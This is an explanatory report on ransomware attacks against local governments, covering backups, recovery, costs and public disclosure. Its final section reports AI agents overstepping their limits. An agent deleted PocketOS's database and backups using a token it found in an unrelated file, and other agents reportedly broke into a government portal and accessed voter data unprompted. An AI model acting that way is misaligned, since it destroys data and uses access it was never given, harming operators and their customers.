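
BlackCat demanded $2.5 million and later lowered its demand to $600,000, but the county refused to pay. Investigators found that the ransomware had hit only 71 of about 10,000 computer systems, but the county kept its network offline while it cleaned and rebuilt its systems, and the main website stayed down for more than five months. Police dispatch was disrupted for weeks. By October 2022 the county was $140 million behind on payments to suppliers, including subsidies for child welfare programs, and was writing many cheques by hand. The attack also exposed the personal details of about 470,000 drivers and 26,000 current and former employees.

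The lack of a response plan probably lengthened the recovery. Staff had no agreed list of which systems to restore first. The committee found that leaders relied more on outside vendors than on county technicians who knew the systems better, and that vendors had destroyed county data unnecessarily. Lisa Black, Bellone's chief deputy, who led the response, disagreed that a plan was essential and called it "yet another tool that you can have in your toolbox".

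On 11 September, three days after the network went offline, Bellone declared a state of emergency. He renewed it every month until December 2023, for 16 declarations in all. Each one let the county sign contracts without competitive bidding or the legislature's approval. Such powers are useful when a county needs forensic experts within days, but they came too late to help with the shutdown and were used mainly for purchasing. Anthony Piccirillo, the Republican legislator who chaired the committee, tried to end the emergency early but failed.

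Newsday reported that a county analysis put the total at $25.7 million, including contracts that ran to the end of 2024 but not overtime. Bellone put the cost of the attack at $5.8 million, mostly for forensics and recovery. The figures differ largely because he excluded new equipment and software, which he considered an investment the county needed anyway. Kennedy made the more serious complaint that, according to his preliminary review, the county had spent $13.8 million on products it did not need or never used, including a $3.2 million security product when its existing software was "more than sufficient". Jason Richberg, the legislature's Democratic minority leader, thought the spending was justified for a county with a $4 billion budget.

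About a third of the money, $8.1 million, went to the security company Palo Alto Networks. The county had also hired the consultancy RedLand Strategies to help coordinate its response, and RedLand was a registered state lobbyist for Palo Alto. RedLand said it had not advised on the choice of vendors, Bellone said it had not influenced purchases, and nobody has accused his officials of wrongdoing. Competitive bids would have made it easier to show that RedLand had no influence. A time limit on the emergency, or a rule requiring the legislature to approve contracts after the first month or so, would have kept most of the speed while preserving more scrutiny.

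### Who was to blame

Bellone blamed the clerk's office, citing the forensic report by Unit 42, which traced the break-in to the clerk's network, the unpatched Log4j flaw and the folder of passwords. He added that Pascale's formal request for better security came in June 2022, six months after the intruders arrived. He also accepted some responsibility for not hiring a security chief and not merging the county's networks. WSHU's *Former Suffolk official defends county's months-long cyberattack response* (2024) reports that Black told the committee in 2024 that the attack had started in the clerk's office, which she described as separate from the county's IT department.

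The clerk's side replied that the centre had turned down its requests and withheld information. Schlussler testified that the county had denied him access to reports he requested on malware entering its network. He argued that a security chief and a response plan would have prevented the disaster. The county put him on paid leave in December 2022, and he moved to sue Bellone for defamation.

The committee adopted its report in September 2024 by six votes to none, with both Democratic members in favour. The report attributed most of the damage to "a failure of leadership" and gave more weight to the pass-through than to the Log4j flaw. Bellone said it confirmed the findings of the county's own forensic investigation.

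All of these accounts come from interested parties. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto, whose security products the county was using, and the heavily redacted version of its report did not explain why those products failed to stop the intruders from moving from the clerk's network to the main one. David Kelley, a former federal prosecutor, wrote another report that blamed the clerk's office, according to News 12, and also appeared before the committee as Mastellon's lawyer. The committee worked for a legislature that had postponed the clerk's firewall funding. The committee also warned that someone might have deleted relevant evidence. Still, the accounts fit together quite well. The intruders came in through the clerk's network, and a new firewall in June could not have kept out people who were already inside. But the IT department opened the pass-through, received the FBI's warning and held the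 logs that the clerk's staff wanted to see.

### Changes since the attack

Bellone hired the county's first chief information security officer, Kenneth Brancik, in 2023. Late that year, Bellone proposed putting Brancik in charge of security policy and compliance for every department, with monthly meetings of all the IT teams. The legislature voted 16 to 0 to shelve the plan. Kennedy said he would not "diminish my independence based on county executive appointees", and Piccirillo wanted to wait for the committee's report. Piccirillo later said there had been "no trust" between the IT department and the other teams.

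There is a good argument for that independence. In 2024 the district attorney began investigating whether people in Bellone's administration had improperly deleted data, which would have been awkward if an appointee of the executive had controlled his computers. The committee partly addressed this objection by proposing a security chief with a fixed term set by the legislature, and a response team with named members from every IT team in the county. A county could go further and limit the security chief's power over other officials' networks to disconnecting them in an emergency, with no right to read their data.

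Brancik left in January 2024, soon after the Republican Edward Romaine took office as county executive, and his post was still vacant that September. The committee's lawyer, Richard Donoghue, told Cybersecurity Dive that by then the county had closed the pass-through and updated its firewalls. But according to Newsday, he called the response plan left over from Bellone's time "a plan to have a plan" because it did not list the servers, their contents or the order in which to restore them. Romaine promised a proper plan by November 2024.

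By December 2026 the county had cyber insurance, which it could not get before the attack, and yearly security training for all staff, according to Newsday's *As tech outages roil systems across U.S* (2026). It also had two chief information security officers, one on site and one off site. In a statement to the newspaper, Romaine mentioned "new procedures and protocols" but did not say whether they let anyone disconnect a network that belongs to another elected official.

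## Nevada, 2025: recovery after the backups were deleted

Ransomware struck Nevada's state government in August 2025. A state is much larger than a city or a county, but this outage also affected county and local services, and the state's after-action report is unusually detailed. Unlike Dallas, Nevada lost the storage volumes that held its backups, which the attacker deleted before encrypting any files.

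Nevada's agencies run their own systems but rely on shared platforms, so a failure in those platforms affects many agencies. More than 60 agencies lost services to some degree, according to a February briefing by the Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026), the state's central IT department.

### 102 days in the network

On 14 May 2025 a state employee accidentally downloaded a system administration tool that contained malware. Criminals had made it look like a tool that IT staff often used, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The technology office calls the method search-result poisoning, which means getting a fake page to appear in search results for a genuine product. The download installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get back into the machine.

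The state's security software found the tool on 26 June, 43 days later, and removed it. But the backdoor kept working, so the attacker had access for another 59 days.

This was probably the state's best chance to stop the attack. Even when an alert ends with "removed", someone has run a malicious program, and staff still have to find out what it did before the software caught it. The ICO's *London Borough of Hackney reprimanded following cyber-attack* (2024) reports that the UK's data protection regulator has penalised organisations for ignoring such alerts, including cases where the software had removed the malware. Staff responding to such an alert would take the machine off the network, look for new accounts and unexplained outgoing connections, and reset every password typed on it. Wiping the machine and reinstalling everything is often quicker than proving that it is clean.

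Large organisations receive too many of these alerts to rebuild a computer after each one, and Suffolk County's staff at times sent theirs to spam folders. But a fake administration tool is aimed at the people whose accounts have the most access to the network, and a rule that staff always investigate alerts on administrators' machines would have covered this case with modest effort. A hijacked agent also needs investigating, because deleting the document that carried the hidden instructions does not undo what the agent did after reading them, such as creating an account or changing a setting.

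### From the password vault to the backups

The attacker became much more active in August. The attacker's software compromised a second user, which gave the attacker control of both users' accounts, according to The Nevada Independent. In the eight days before the encryption, the attacker operated state computers remotely through an encrypted tunnel that could bypass the state's security controls. From there the attacker reached a password vault server and took the passwords of 26 accounts.

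A password vault stores the passwords for many accounts in one protected place, so that staff do not reuse them or keep them in a document. This is far safer than a folder of passwords like the one in Suffolk County, but because the vault holds the most valuable passwords, the few accounts that can open it need more protection than almost anything else on the network.

On 24 August the attacker deleted the backup volumes, changed security settings so that unauthorised code could run, and launched the ransomware. Deleting the backups first makes sense for an attacker, because the victim has no reason to be alarmed while everything still works. It is also routine, and the *Inhibit System Recovery* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists Akira, Avaddon, Black Basta and many other ransomware programs that delete backups or Windows' built-in recovery copies.

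The state noticed that day, 102 days after the download, although its security software had detected part of the intrusion in June. An outside expert told the Associated Press that organisations typically need seven to eight months to discover an intruder, so Nevada had done better than usual. Dallas made the same weak comparison.

Deleting the backups could have served as a last warning. Backup systems delete old copies on a schedule, but people rarely delete whole volumes by hand, so an alarm for manual volume deletion would seldom go off by mistake. Requiring a second person to approve such a deletion would be better still, unless the attacker had taken over both people's accounts.

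### What makes a backup separate

Nevada's backups were not separate from the live system. An intruder who had entered through an employee's computer could reach the backups through the live network and destroy them. One of the stolen passwords may have opened the backup system directly, or it may only have helped the attacker get there.

A backup in another building or with a cloud provider is still exposed if the administrator account that runs the live servers can also delete it. Protecting a backup therefore depends on limiting who can delete it, and there are several ways to do this.

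The simplest option is to give the backup system its own accounts, outside the main login system, and keep their passwords out of the main vault. This fails if an administrator signs in to both systems from the same infected laptop. Storage with a time lock is stronger because it blocks every request to delete a copy before a set date, even from its own administrator. It costs more because the organisation has to keep paying for copies it no longer wants, and someone still has to protect the account with the storage provider. A network intruder cannot reach a disk or tape that staff disconnect after each backup, but this copy is also the most out of date. If staff connect it once a week, the organisation could lose up to a week's work.

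Most local governments would benefit from keeping a locked copy of recent data and a disconnected copy of their most essential systems. They also have to practise restoring from both, since a backup that has never been restored may turn out to be incomplete.

An AI agent with an administrator's credentials can also delete whatever the administrator can delete. An agent did so at PocketOS in 2026, destroying the company's database and its backups. A time lock on backups would stop a careless agent as surely as it stops a criminal, and nobody would have to predict how the agent might go wrong.

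### Four weeks of recovery

The Nevada Governor's Technology Office first saw the attack as a major outage of its virtual machines, which are software-based computers, many of them sharing one physical server. According to its briefing, staff identified ransomware, started the response plan, told the state's chief information officer and the governor's office, and isolated the affected systems "immediately". The briefing gives no times for these steps, so they are hard to compare with Dallas's. The Nevada Independent reported that the state found the attacker's payment instructions about eight hours after the attack, roughly as long as Dallas's incident team took to see its own ransom note.

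The state paid no ransom and restored its services in 28 days. It recovered about 90% of the affected data, according to *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025), the governor's office announcement of 5 November. A specialist vendor restored the data even though the attacker had deleted the backup volumes. Deleting data often removes only the index that shows where the data is. The contents can stay on the disks until something overwrites them, and a specialist may be able to reconstruct them. This kind of recovery is unreliable, because an attacker who also overwrites the disks leaves much less to recover.

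The governor's office set the order in which services came back, and state employees received their pay on time. Somebody senior has to set this order because technical staff can settle only part of it. They know that the login system must work before the applications that depend on it, but they cannot easily decide whether payroll should come before licensing, and every agency will have reasons for going first. Suffolk County had no agreed order. In Nevada, the agencies could not overrule the governor's office, although a list written beforehand would have saved the governor's staff from making these choices during the attack.

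Nevada also avoided a false start like Dallas's. Staff checked each system before switching it back on, and the technology office says the goal was to restore services safely rather than "quickly at all costs". During the first days, the state closed its offices to visitors, partly to prevent further damage.

Outside help arrived fast because Nevada had cyber insurance and had negotiated contracts with specialists in advance, so vendors could start work within hours. Such contracts give a government the speed of Suffolk County's emergency purchases without the suspicion those purchases drew. Even a small town could have one, perhaps through its state or jointly with its neighbours.

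The vendors cost $1.3 million, which the insurance covered, according to the governor's office. State employees worked 4,212 hours of overtime, which cost about $211,000 in wages. "I think they got lucky," said Cameron Call, chief technology officer of the Las Vegas security company Blue Paladin, who found the total low compared with other attacks. He was unsure whether it included the economic cost of having the state offline for so long. The total excludes both that cost and the ordinary working hours that staff spent on the recovery. Dallas counted all of its employees' hours, so its figure cannot be compared with Nevada's.

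### Credit for the backups

In its after-action report, the state credits its recovery partly to "robust backup and recovery systems", although the report also records the deletion of the backup volumes. Read generously, "recovery systems" includes the vendors, contracts and practised plans, all of which worked. But an official elsewhere who read only that line would conclude that Nevada's backups had survived the attack.

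The February briefing is even vaguer. It states that the attacker "attempted to disrupt recovery by deleting or degrading backups", which could describe a failed attempt. The Las Vegas television station KTNV, summarising the full report, said the hackers deleted the backup volumes. The briefing's planned changes include stronger login checks, an inventory of systems and their dependencies, joint exercises between agencies and clearer rules about who decides what, but no change to the backups.

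Info-Tech Research Group, the advisory firm that wrote the report, presents Nevada as a customer success story and counts the report's boost to the state's "public credibility" among the results. So, as with the Dallas report, the praise deserves less weight than the dates and admissions. The more useful lesson is that Nevada recovered despite weak backups because it had good contracts and a vendor that could retrieve deleted data.

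### Execute, then communicate

Nevada followed a rule that its report calls "execute, then communicate": staff first take a protective step, such as closing off an account, and officials announce it afterwards. Before releasing any detail, officials asked four questions, which the Nevada Governor's Technology Office sets out in its briefing:

1. Would the information help the public take the right action?
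2. Could it give the attacker more leverage?
3. Have the police or other partners asked the state to hold back specifics?
4. Has the state already put its protective measures in place?

There is a good case for the rule because attackers can read press releases. If a government announces that it will reset all passwords tomorrow, an intruder has a day to use the old ones. If it announces that it has lost its backups, the ransom demand may go up. The questions also help a press officer decide quickly under pressure, when the alternative is often a long argument among lawyers. Nevada combined them with a single public website for recovery news and scheduled updates tied to services it had confirmed were working, which made agencies less likely to contradict one another.

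The state's first public statements illustrate this test. On 25 August it described the attack as a "network security incident", said that state offices would pause in-person services that day, and warned that some websites and phone lines might be slow or unavailable (Nevada Governor's Office, *State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues*, 2025). It added that people could still call 911. A resident planning to visit a state office needed this information but did not need to know that the cause was ransomware.

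The objection is that residents learn of risks late. Officials declined to tell KTNV whether the state had paid a ransom, and the public learned the answer only from the report, 73 days after the encryption. That delay did little harm to most people, but a delay in disclosing stolen personal data could do more, because people may not know to watch their bank accounts or block new credit in their names until someone tells them. The attacker in Nevada had spent days going through the state's files and directories.

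The four questions are weakest in this situation. The first gives officials a reason to speak, the other three can give them reasons to wait, and the list does not settle which should take priority. It also sets no time limit, although a police request can last as long as the investigation and protective measures can take weeks. Two additions would answer most of the objection. First, officials would issue any warning people need to protect themselves, even if the other answers favour waiting, but would leave out details useful to the attacker. Foster City's prompt advice to change passwords would easily qualify, since it helped residents and gave the attackers no useful information. Second, officials would set a fixed date on which they must reconsider whatever they have held back.

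Still, officials can add to a brief statement later, but they have to retract false reassurance such as Columbus, Ohio, gave in 2024. The test also needs adjusting for AI agents. When an agent causes an incident on its own, no attacker is reading the news and no ransom is being negotiated, so the second question seldom gives officials a reason to withhold information.

### Hackney, 2020

Attackers also deleted backups at the London borough of Hackney in October 2020. They encrypted 440,000 files and then deleted 10% of the council's backup before staff intervened, according to the ICO. The attack affected at least 280,000 residents and other people, including staff. The attackers had exploited a dormant account whose password was the same as its username.

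The share of a backup that survives is evidently a poor guide to how long recovery will take. Hackney kept about nine-tenths of its backup, and Nevada recovered about nine-tenths of its data. Nevada's services were back in 28 days, but some of Hackney's did not return to normal until 2022. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, says that some of Hackney's data was lost completely.

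Hackney's recovery took longer partly because the council chose to replace systems, which is slower than restoring them but leaves the council with better ones. Rob Miller, then the council's strategic director for customer and workplace, said Hackney spent its recovery money on the move to cloud services that it had already planned, according to UKAuthority's *Hackney Council aligns cyber recovery with modernisation*. Staff were also dealing with the Covid-19 pandemic. The council spent £12 million directly on the recovery in 2021–22, and its council tax and social care systems were among the last to return.

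Miller also described how separate logins protected some of Hackney's services. The council's email, website, contact centre and many of its files were already in the cloud, and they stayed available throughout because the council did not control access to them through its old Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins. Miller said that if it had, the cloud services would have been out of reach as well. A council that has moved everything to the cloud but still uses one old login system for all of it could lose access to everything at once.

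The regulator considered a fine but issued a reprimand in 2024, partly because of the council's response to the attack. Hackney had told all its residents about the attack and notified in person those it judged to be at significant risk. The council rejects the finding that it breached its security obligations. It accuses the regulator, in its *Response to Information Commissioner's Office cyberattack investigation*, of having "misunderstood the facts and misapplied the law" and of exaggerating the risk to residents, but it decided not to spend money on a challenge. The statement does not dispute the account of the backups.

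### Hamilton, 2024

Hamilton, Ontario, came closest to having backups that worked as intended. On 25 February 2024, ransomware disabled about 80% of the city's network. The city said in July 2025 that the attackers had tried to destroy all of the backups but failed, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). The city refused to pay a ransom of about C$18.5 million and restored most of its data itself.

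Even so, the recovery was slow. The city had 231 applications, according to the City of Hamilton's *Cybersecurity Update* of August 2024. The city says it had restored about 70% of them by mid-October, nearly eight months after the attack. A few systems could not be recovered, including those for permits and licensing, fire department records and traffic signal management. The city said the attackers failed to destroy *all* the backups, so they may have destroyed some, which might explain these losses. Alternatively, these systems may never have had a usable backup. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, draws the lesson that having backups is different from being able to restore operations quickly.

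By the end of June 2025 the city had spent C$18.3 million, nearly as much as the ransom, including C$14 million on outside experts. Its insurer paid nothing because the policy excluded losses whose root cause was missing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The city had not finished introducing it. Councillor Brad Clark said the insurer had asked for it in late 2022 and the city had known in 2023 that it did not comply. An outside review found that the refusal followed the terms of the policy, and the city did not go to court.

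Hamilton told the public about a "cybersecurity incident" the next day and confirmed on 4 March that it was ransomware, according to the City of Hamilton's *Cybersecurity Incident Response*, a dated list of its announcements. An impact report followed in June. But councillors pressed staff on why a full report had taken 17 months, according to CHCH's *Councillors seek answers after Hamilton denied insurance claim for 2024 cyberattack*. Clark complained that staff had not told the council about the missing login protection, so it had no chance to fix the problem before the attack. Nevada's four questions would not have addressed his complaint, because they cover only what officials tell the public once an attack has begun.

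## Columbus, 2024, and St. Paul, 2025: what residents were told

On 13 August 2024, the mayor of Columbus, Ohio, said that the data stolen from his city was useless to the criminals who took it. Four days later he said he had been wrong. When criminals attacked St. Paul, Minnesota, a year later, officials claimed less about the stolen data and had less to retract. The two cases are useful to compare because both cities shut down their own networks and kept the criminals from holding their systems to ransom, though Columbus lost far more sensitive data.

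### Columbus before the mayor's statement

An analyst in Columbus's technology department noticed suspicious activity on Thursday, 18 July 2024. Experts found an intruder, and the city took its systems offline at 11:31 that night, according to a fact sheet that the City of Columbus (2024) issued on 13 August. The same night, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Over the weekend, officials decided to tell people that CrowdStrike had not caused the city's outage, and on Monday they announced the cyberattack.

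A week later, the city reported in *Columbus Thwarted Ransomware Encryption of its IT Infrastructure* (2024) that it had stopped the attackers from encrypting its systems. Officials also said that the intruders had got in through a download from a website, not through an email link as investigators had first believed. The correction did the city no harm because nobody had relied on the earlier finding.

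But the intruders had already copied data. On 30 July investigators found that the intruders had gained access to employees' personal information, and the city offered its staff credit monitoring. The ransomware group Rhysida tried to auction what it described as 6.5 terabytes of city data on 31 July and again on 7 August. On 8 August it published data on the dark web, sites reached with special software such as the Tor browser.

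By then the city was under pressure to say more. Shawn Waldman, who runs a security company in Dayton, said the city should tell the public what had happened and advise the people whose data was exposed, according to WOSU's *Experts criticize Columbus' communication after cyber attacks* (2024). That criticism was fair, but it may have tempted the mayor to announce good news too early.

### "Encrypted or corrupted"

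Mayor Andrew Ginther told reporters on 13 August that "all of the information that was taken was encrypted or corrupted", according to WOSU's *Columbus mayor says data stolen by hackers was unusable* (2024). He said no employees had been put at risk and he did not think other residents had been either. Police officers had already sued the city, saying they had received alerts that someone was using their personal information. Ginther said the city suspected a different criminal group.

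The city was more careful in its fact sheet from the same day. It described "the majority" of the data as unusable and said that staff were still analysing "miscellaneous other files". As of 9 August, staff had not found personal information in the published data, but they had evidence that the intruders had been in the payroll system long enough to view some files. Ginther also used the word "majority" at one point, according to StateScoop's *Columbus, Ohio's messy ransomware saga underscores legal gray areas* (2024). But he also said "all", and he said that nobody was at risk while staff were still analysing the files.

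The evidence for even the careful version of the claim was weak. Investigators could not read the backup files, but a database backup can be unreadable until someone loads it into the right software. Officials also took the failed auctions as a sign that the data was worthless. Luke Connolly, an analyst at the security firm Emsisoft, told StateScoop that a failed sale does not prove this and that he had been able to view many of the documents. The city later weakened its claim about the auction too, writing in court that it had failed "in whole or in part".

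The mayor's claim that none of the files contained readable personal data was also very easy to refute. The city had to check every file to be sure of it, but anyone with the Tor browser and enough time could download the same files and disprove it by finding one exception. Nevada's four questions would not have caught the mistake, because they cover whether information is useful or dangerous, not whether it is true.

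### The researcher and the correction

Later on 13 August, a reporter from the local NBC station asked the city about a man who said he had downloaded the data, according to the City of Columbus' *Complaint* (2024). The man was David Leroy Ross, a security researcher who uses the name Connor Goodwolf. He showed reporters records of people who had visited City Hall and of domestic violence victims, and journalists contacted some of the people named. He also found names, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who had dealt with the fire division, some of whom had only needed help with a smoke detector.

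On 16 August the city extended its offer of two years' free credit monitoring to all residents, and to anyone else whose information it or the municipal court held. At a press conference the next day, Ginther confirmed that the published data included personal information and the city prosecutor's database, which held information on defendants, victims and witnesses. He said his earlier statement was inaccurate, though based on the best information he had, and added, "I accept full responsibility", according to WYSU's *Columbus Mayor Andrew Ginther confirms personal information on dark web following cyberattack* (2024).

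The mayor handled the correction well, withdrawing the mistaken claim in public within days and telling people what help they could get. But the four-day delay mattered more to some residents than to others. City Attorney Zach Klein had asked a legal aid organisation to help people who now needed civil protection orders, which courts issue to keep a dangerous person away, but a crime victim who believed the mayor on Tuesday had no reason to seek one before Saturday.

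Ross did not blame Ginther and thought subordinates had given the mayor bad information, according to WOSU's *One year later, little details or accountability shown by Columbus officials* (2025). That is plausible, but the city's own fact sheet contained the caveats, so somebody at City Hall knew that the analysis was unfinished.

### The lawsuit

On 29 August the city sued Ross for more than $25,000 in damages and asked a court to stop him from accessing, downloading or sharing the data. A judge granted a temporary restraining order that day. The city's lawyers wrote in the complaint that reporters had warned them the previous afternoon about records identifying undercover police officers and child victims, and that Ross was threatening to build a website with the data. They also described the stolen databases as among the city's "most sensitive", 16 days after the mayor called the data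 unusable.

The city's argument had merit. Few people look for files on the dark web, and a criminal overseas has little interest in where a particular witness lives. A violent former partner in Columbus may be very interested, and a searchable local website could have put such witnesses in danger even though the data was already technically public.

But the order could not remove the data from the dark web, and the city was suing the man whose evidence had exposed its mistake. The next researcher who finds a city's data may decide that telling a reporter or the city isn't worth the legal risk.

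The two sides settled in October. The Franklin County Court of Common Pleas' *Agreed Permanent Injunction* (2024) bars Ross from sharing personal identifiers or anything from the prosecutor and crime databases. He may pass data to the police and the city's lawyers and publish records that the city agrees are public. In return, the city dropped the suit. The Columbus City Attorney's Office said that he remained free to describe the breach to reporters. These terms protected victims without silencing him, and the city might have got similar terms by approaching him in mid-August.

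### Half a million people and no report

In November the city told Maine's attorney general that the attack had affected 500,000 people, the figure given in *City of Columbus, Ohio cyberattack by Rhysida affected 500,000 residents* (2024). By early 2025 about 21,700 people, roughly 4% of that number, had signed up for credit monitoring, according to Axios. Many people ignore such offers anyway, so the low sign-up rate does not measure how many people the mayor's first statement had reassured.

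The review of the files took much longer than the mayor's statement implied. In early 2025, the City of Columbus announced in *Columbus Identifies Protected Health Information from Cyberattack* (2025) that it had also found health information in the files. The council was still considering an ordinance to let reviewers examine the criminal justice records in the stolen databases.

Columbus has not fully explained the attack. In September 2024 the council planned to hold a hearing and release a report, and a law firm working for the city was later expected to publish one. In March 2026 the report was still unpublished and officials said the investigation was continuing, according to Hoodline's *Columbus Left In The Dark As City Sits On Cyberattack Tell-All* (2026), which relayed a local television report. The report does not appear to have come out since. *Columbus' IT director retiring nearly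 two years after major cyber attack* (Shillcock, 2026) reported that the technology director, Sam Orth, was retiring by June. A criminal investigation is a reason to leave findings out of a report, but Dallas, which also had one, withheld some findings and published the rest within five months.

### St. Paul's four days

St. Paul's first alert came on Friday, 25 July 2025, from a backup server at the regional water utility. Security software had flagged odd behaviour on service accounts with broad access. Staff deactivated the accounts and isolated the servers. According to Route Fifty, Jaime Wascalus, the city's chief information officer, said staff at first thought the incident was one of the many attacks the city repels, but it soon looked "bigger than we had originally thought".

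On 26 July, St. Paul hired a response firm, which began a forensic investigation. On 27 July, the city cut off remote access for most staff but kept it for public safety. On 28 July, the intruders tried to encrypt the city's virtual servers, and officials shut down the whole network. On 29 July, Mayor Melvin Carter declared a local emergency and told the public about the attack. The governor sent the Minnesota National Guard's cyber team, whose 34 members spent 17 days helping to install security software and get police and fire systems working. On 1 August, the city council extended the emergency by 90 days.

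On 11 August, after the city refused to pay, the criminals published the stolen files. Carter held a press conference the same day. Officials said that the files came from a parks and recreation drive, that they were reviewing them to see who was affected, and that every employee could get a year of free identity protection. In its report of 2 July 2026, the City of Saint Paul gave a final count of 12,484 people affected and listed Social Security numbers and dates of birth among the stolen details.

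St. Paul's statements were incomplete. The City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), a set of documents for state legislators, describes the leak as "employee-related data", but the 2026 count also included volunteers and recreation programme participants. The free protection in August had gone only to employees, so a resident who had signed up for a parks activity had little reason to take precautions for nearly 11 months. This was a milder version of the Columbus mistake, though it could have been serious if the theft had been larger.

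Officials also told the legislators that regular backups had limited how much the criminals stole, but backups don't stop anyone from copying data. They claimed to have contained the threat quickly in the first three days, but the intruders were still able to attempt encryption on the fourth.

Both cities used "operational" loosely, as Dallas had. Columbus announced that its 911 system had remained operational, while the mayor told a television station that the city's dispatch centres were working on paper. St. Paul said its emergency services had remained operational, but the computers in its police cars did not meet the security requirements to reconnect to the dispatch system until 5 August. Calls were getting through, so the cities could have said "We are answering every call, but more slowly", which would have been just as reassuring and easier to defend.

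| | Columbus | St. Paul |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 18 July 2024 | 25 July 2025 |
| Network shutdown | 18 July | 28 July |
| First public announcement | 22 July | 29 July |
| Criminals publish data | 8 August | 11 August |
| First description of that data | 13 August: unusable, nobody at risk | 11 August: from a parks drive, review under way |
| Correction | 17 August, by the mayor | None announced, but the final count went beyond employees |
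| People affected | 500,000 | 12,484 |
| Full after-action report | Unpublished in March 2026 | Still in preparation in March 2026 |

Both cities told the public about the attacks four days after the first alert. Their first wording differed. St. Paul called its attack a "digital security incident" and only later confirmed that it was ransomware, according to Built In's *Lessons From a Major Cyber Attack on a City Government*. Mayor Carter's main challenger in that year's election called for more transparency. But the vague term did not mislead anyone about what to do, and the city never had to withdraw it.

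### Shutting down as a precaution

A precautionary shutdown means disconnecting systems that may still be unaffected so that an intruder cannot reach them. Columbus did this within hours of finding the intruder. St. Paul first disconnected individual servers and remote access, and shut everything down only after encryption had started, so its full shutdown was only partly precautionary.

A fast shutdown like Columbus's keeps data usable but cannot recover copies that attackers have already taken. It also disrupts services, and Ginther acknowledged that the shutdown, not the hack itself, was why some were still not working. At the end of October 2024, more than three months after the shutdown, Columbus had restored only 75% of its technology services, according to WOSU's *Columbus won't meet end of October goal to fully restore tech services* (2024). Some systems came back only in 2025.

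Even so, both cities were probably right to disconnect quickly, since Dallas waited eight hours to start disconnecting and lost 230 servers to encryption. An AI agent hosted by a vendor would need a different response, because cutting the city's internet connection would keep the agent out of the city's own servers but not out of any cloud service it had a login for.

### When email and phones are down

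A shutdown also takes away the channels a city would normally use to explain it. On 29 July, Columbus's external email worked only on city devices inside city buildings, and until late October its staff went online through limited Wi-Fi or mobile connections.

St. Paul's email and chat ran in Microsoft's cloud and kept working at first. The city did not confirm that they were clean until 31 July, six days after the first alert. Until then, an intruder with the right account could have read messages about the response. A response team can avoid this risk by using separate accounts on a service the organisation does not normally use.

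The city set up temporary phone numbers for residents through Zendesk, a cloud-based customer service product, and trained extra employees to answer calls. It printed pay statements for its staff. When email and chat went offline for a time in August, it sent alerts through Everbridge, an emergency notification service that reaches people who have enrolled. But staff were still receiving enrolment instructions on 9 August, two weeks into the incident. It is much easier to collect mobile numbers and print a copy before an incident.

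Staff also need a way to tell whether a message is genuine. Intruders who may control email accounts could send instructions that appear to come from the head of IT, or fake password reset links. St. Paul therefore reset passwords in person. From 10 August, employees came to an auditorium, where staff and Guard members verified their identity, helped them set new passwords and scanned their devices. Nearly 1,000 of about 3,500 employees came on the first day, and more than 3,000 had come by the end.

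St. Paul also had to reassure other organisations. Partners such as Ramsey County reconnected their email with the city's only after 20 August, when the city sent them a statement, signed by its response firm, that its email system was secure. A smaller council could prepare by agreeing with its neighbours beforehand on what proof of security they would accept.

### Does detail help the attackers?

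Some details can help attackers, which is why Nevada's officials took protective steps before announcing them. St. Paul told legislators it would not publicly discuss the criminal investigation, who was responsible, specific forensic evidence or operational security. It did share technical traces of the attack with the state's IT agency, and these went to other public bodies across Minnesota on 31 July, so defenders could use them without the city publishing them.

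Columbus gave residents wrong information about the stolen files. The correct information would not have helped Rhysida, which already had the files and knew whether it could open them, but residents needed it. A stronger objection to disclosure is that it can alert other people, such as a stalker who learns from the news that a prosecutor's database is online. A city can reduce that risk by naming the kinds of people affected and leaving out file names and directions for finding the data, but it cannot warn victims without also alerting some of the people they fear.

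This still leaves a conflict between speed and accuracy, which people tend to overlook when they worry about attackers. Waiting for the full review would have meant months of silence in both cities, but Columbus could have issued an early statement as limited as Foster City's. On 13 August it could have said that it had found no readable personal information so far, that it was still looking, and that anyone who had dealt with the police, the courts or the fire division should act as though their details were public. If the data had turned out to be unreadable, some residents would have frozen their credit unnecessarily, but a freeze is free in the United States and easy to undo.

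## PocketOS, 2026: an AI agent that deleted a company's database and its backups

Human criminals attacked Dallas, Suffolk County, Nevada, Columbus and St. Paul. No public body appears to have reported an AI agent destroying its records, at least in English, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because many government incidents stay private. The closest known cases are intrusions. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent on an internal test broke into an Australian government statistics portal and gained the ability to write files to its server. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Anthropic's Claude model reportedly accessed voter data in Georgia without a human prompting it, and officials said there was no foul play, according to Scripps News' *An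 AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026).

PocketOS, a small American company, offers a better-documented example of lost records. It makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database and the backups stored with it. Both PocketOS and its hosting provider published accounts of the incident, which most governments don't do.

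The rental businesses lost their records even though they had not deployed an agent and had no say in how PocketOS used one. A council that buys its case-management software from a supplier could lose its records in the same way, even if it has never used an agent itself.

### Nine seconds

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published the fullest account of the deletion the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, an agent was doing a routine job on the afternoon of Friday 24 April in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software for trying out changes. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some accounts date the deletion to 25 April, the day Crane posted, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) also puts it on the 24th.

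The agent's login details did not work. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on the servers of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this, it used an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token so that his company could add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it also allowed its holder to delete storage.

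The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system checked that the token was valid and carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The operation took nine seconds.

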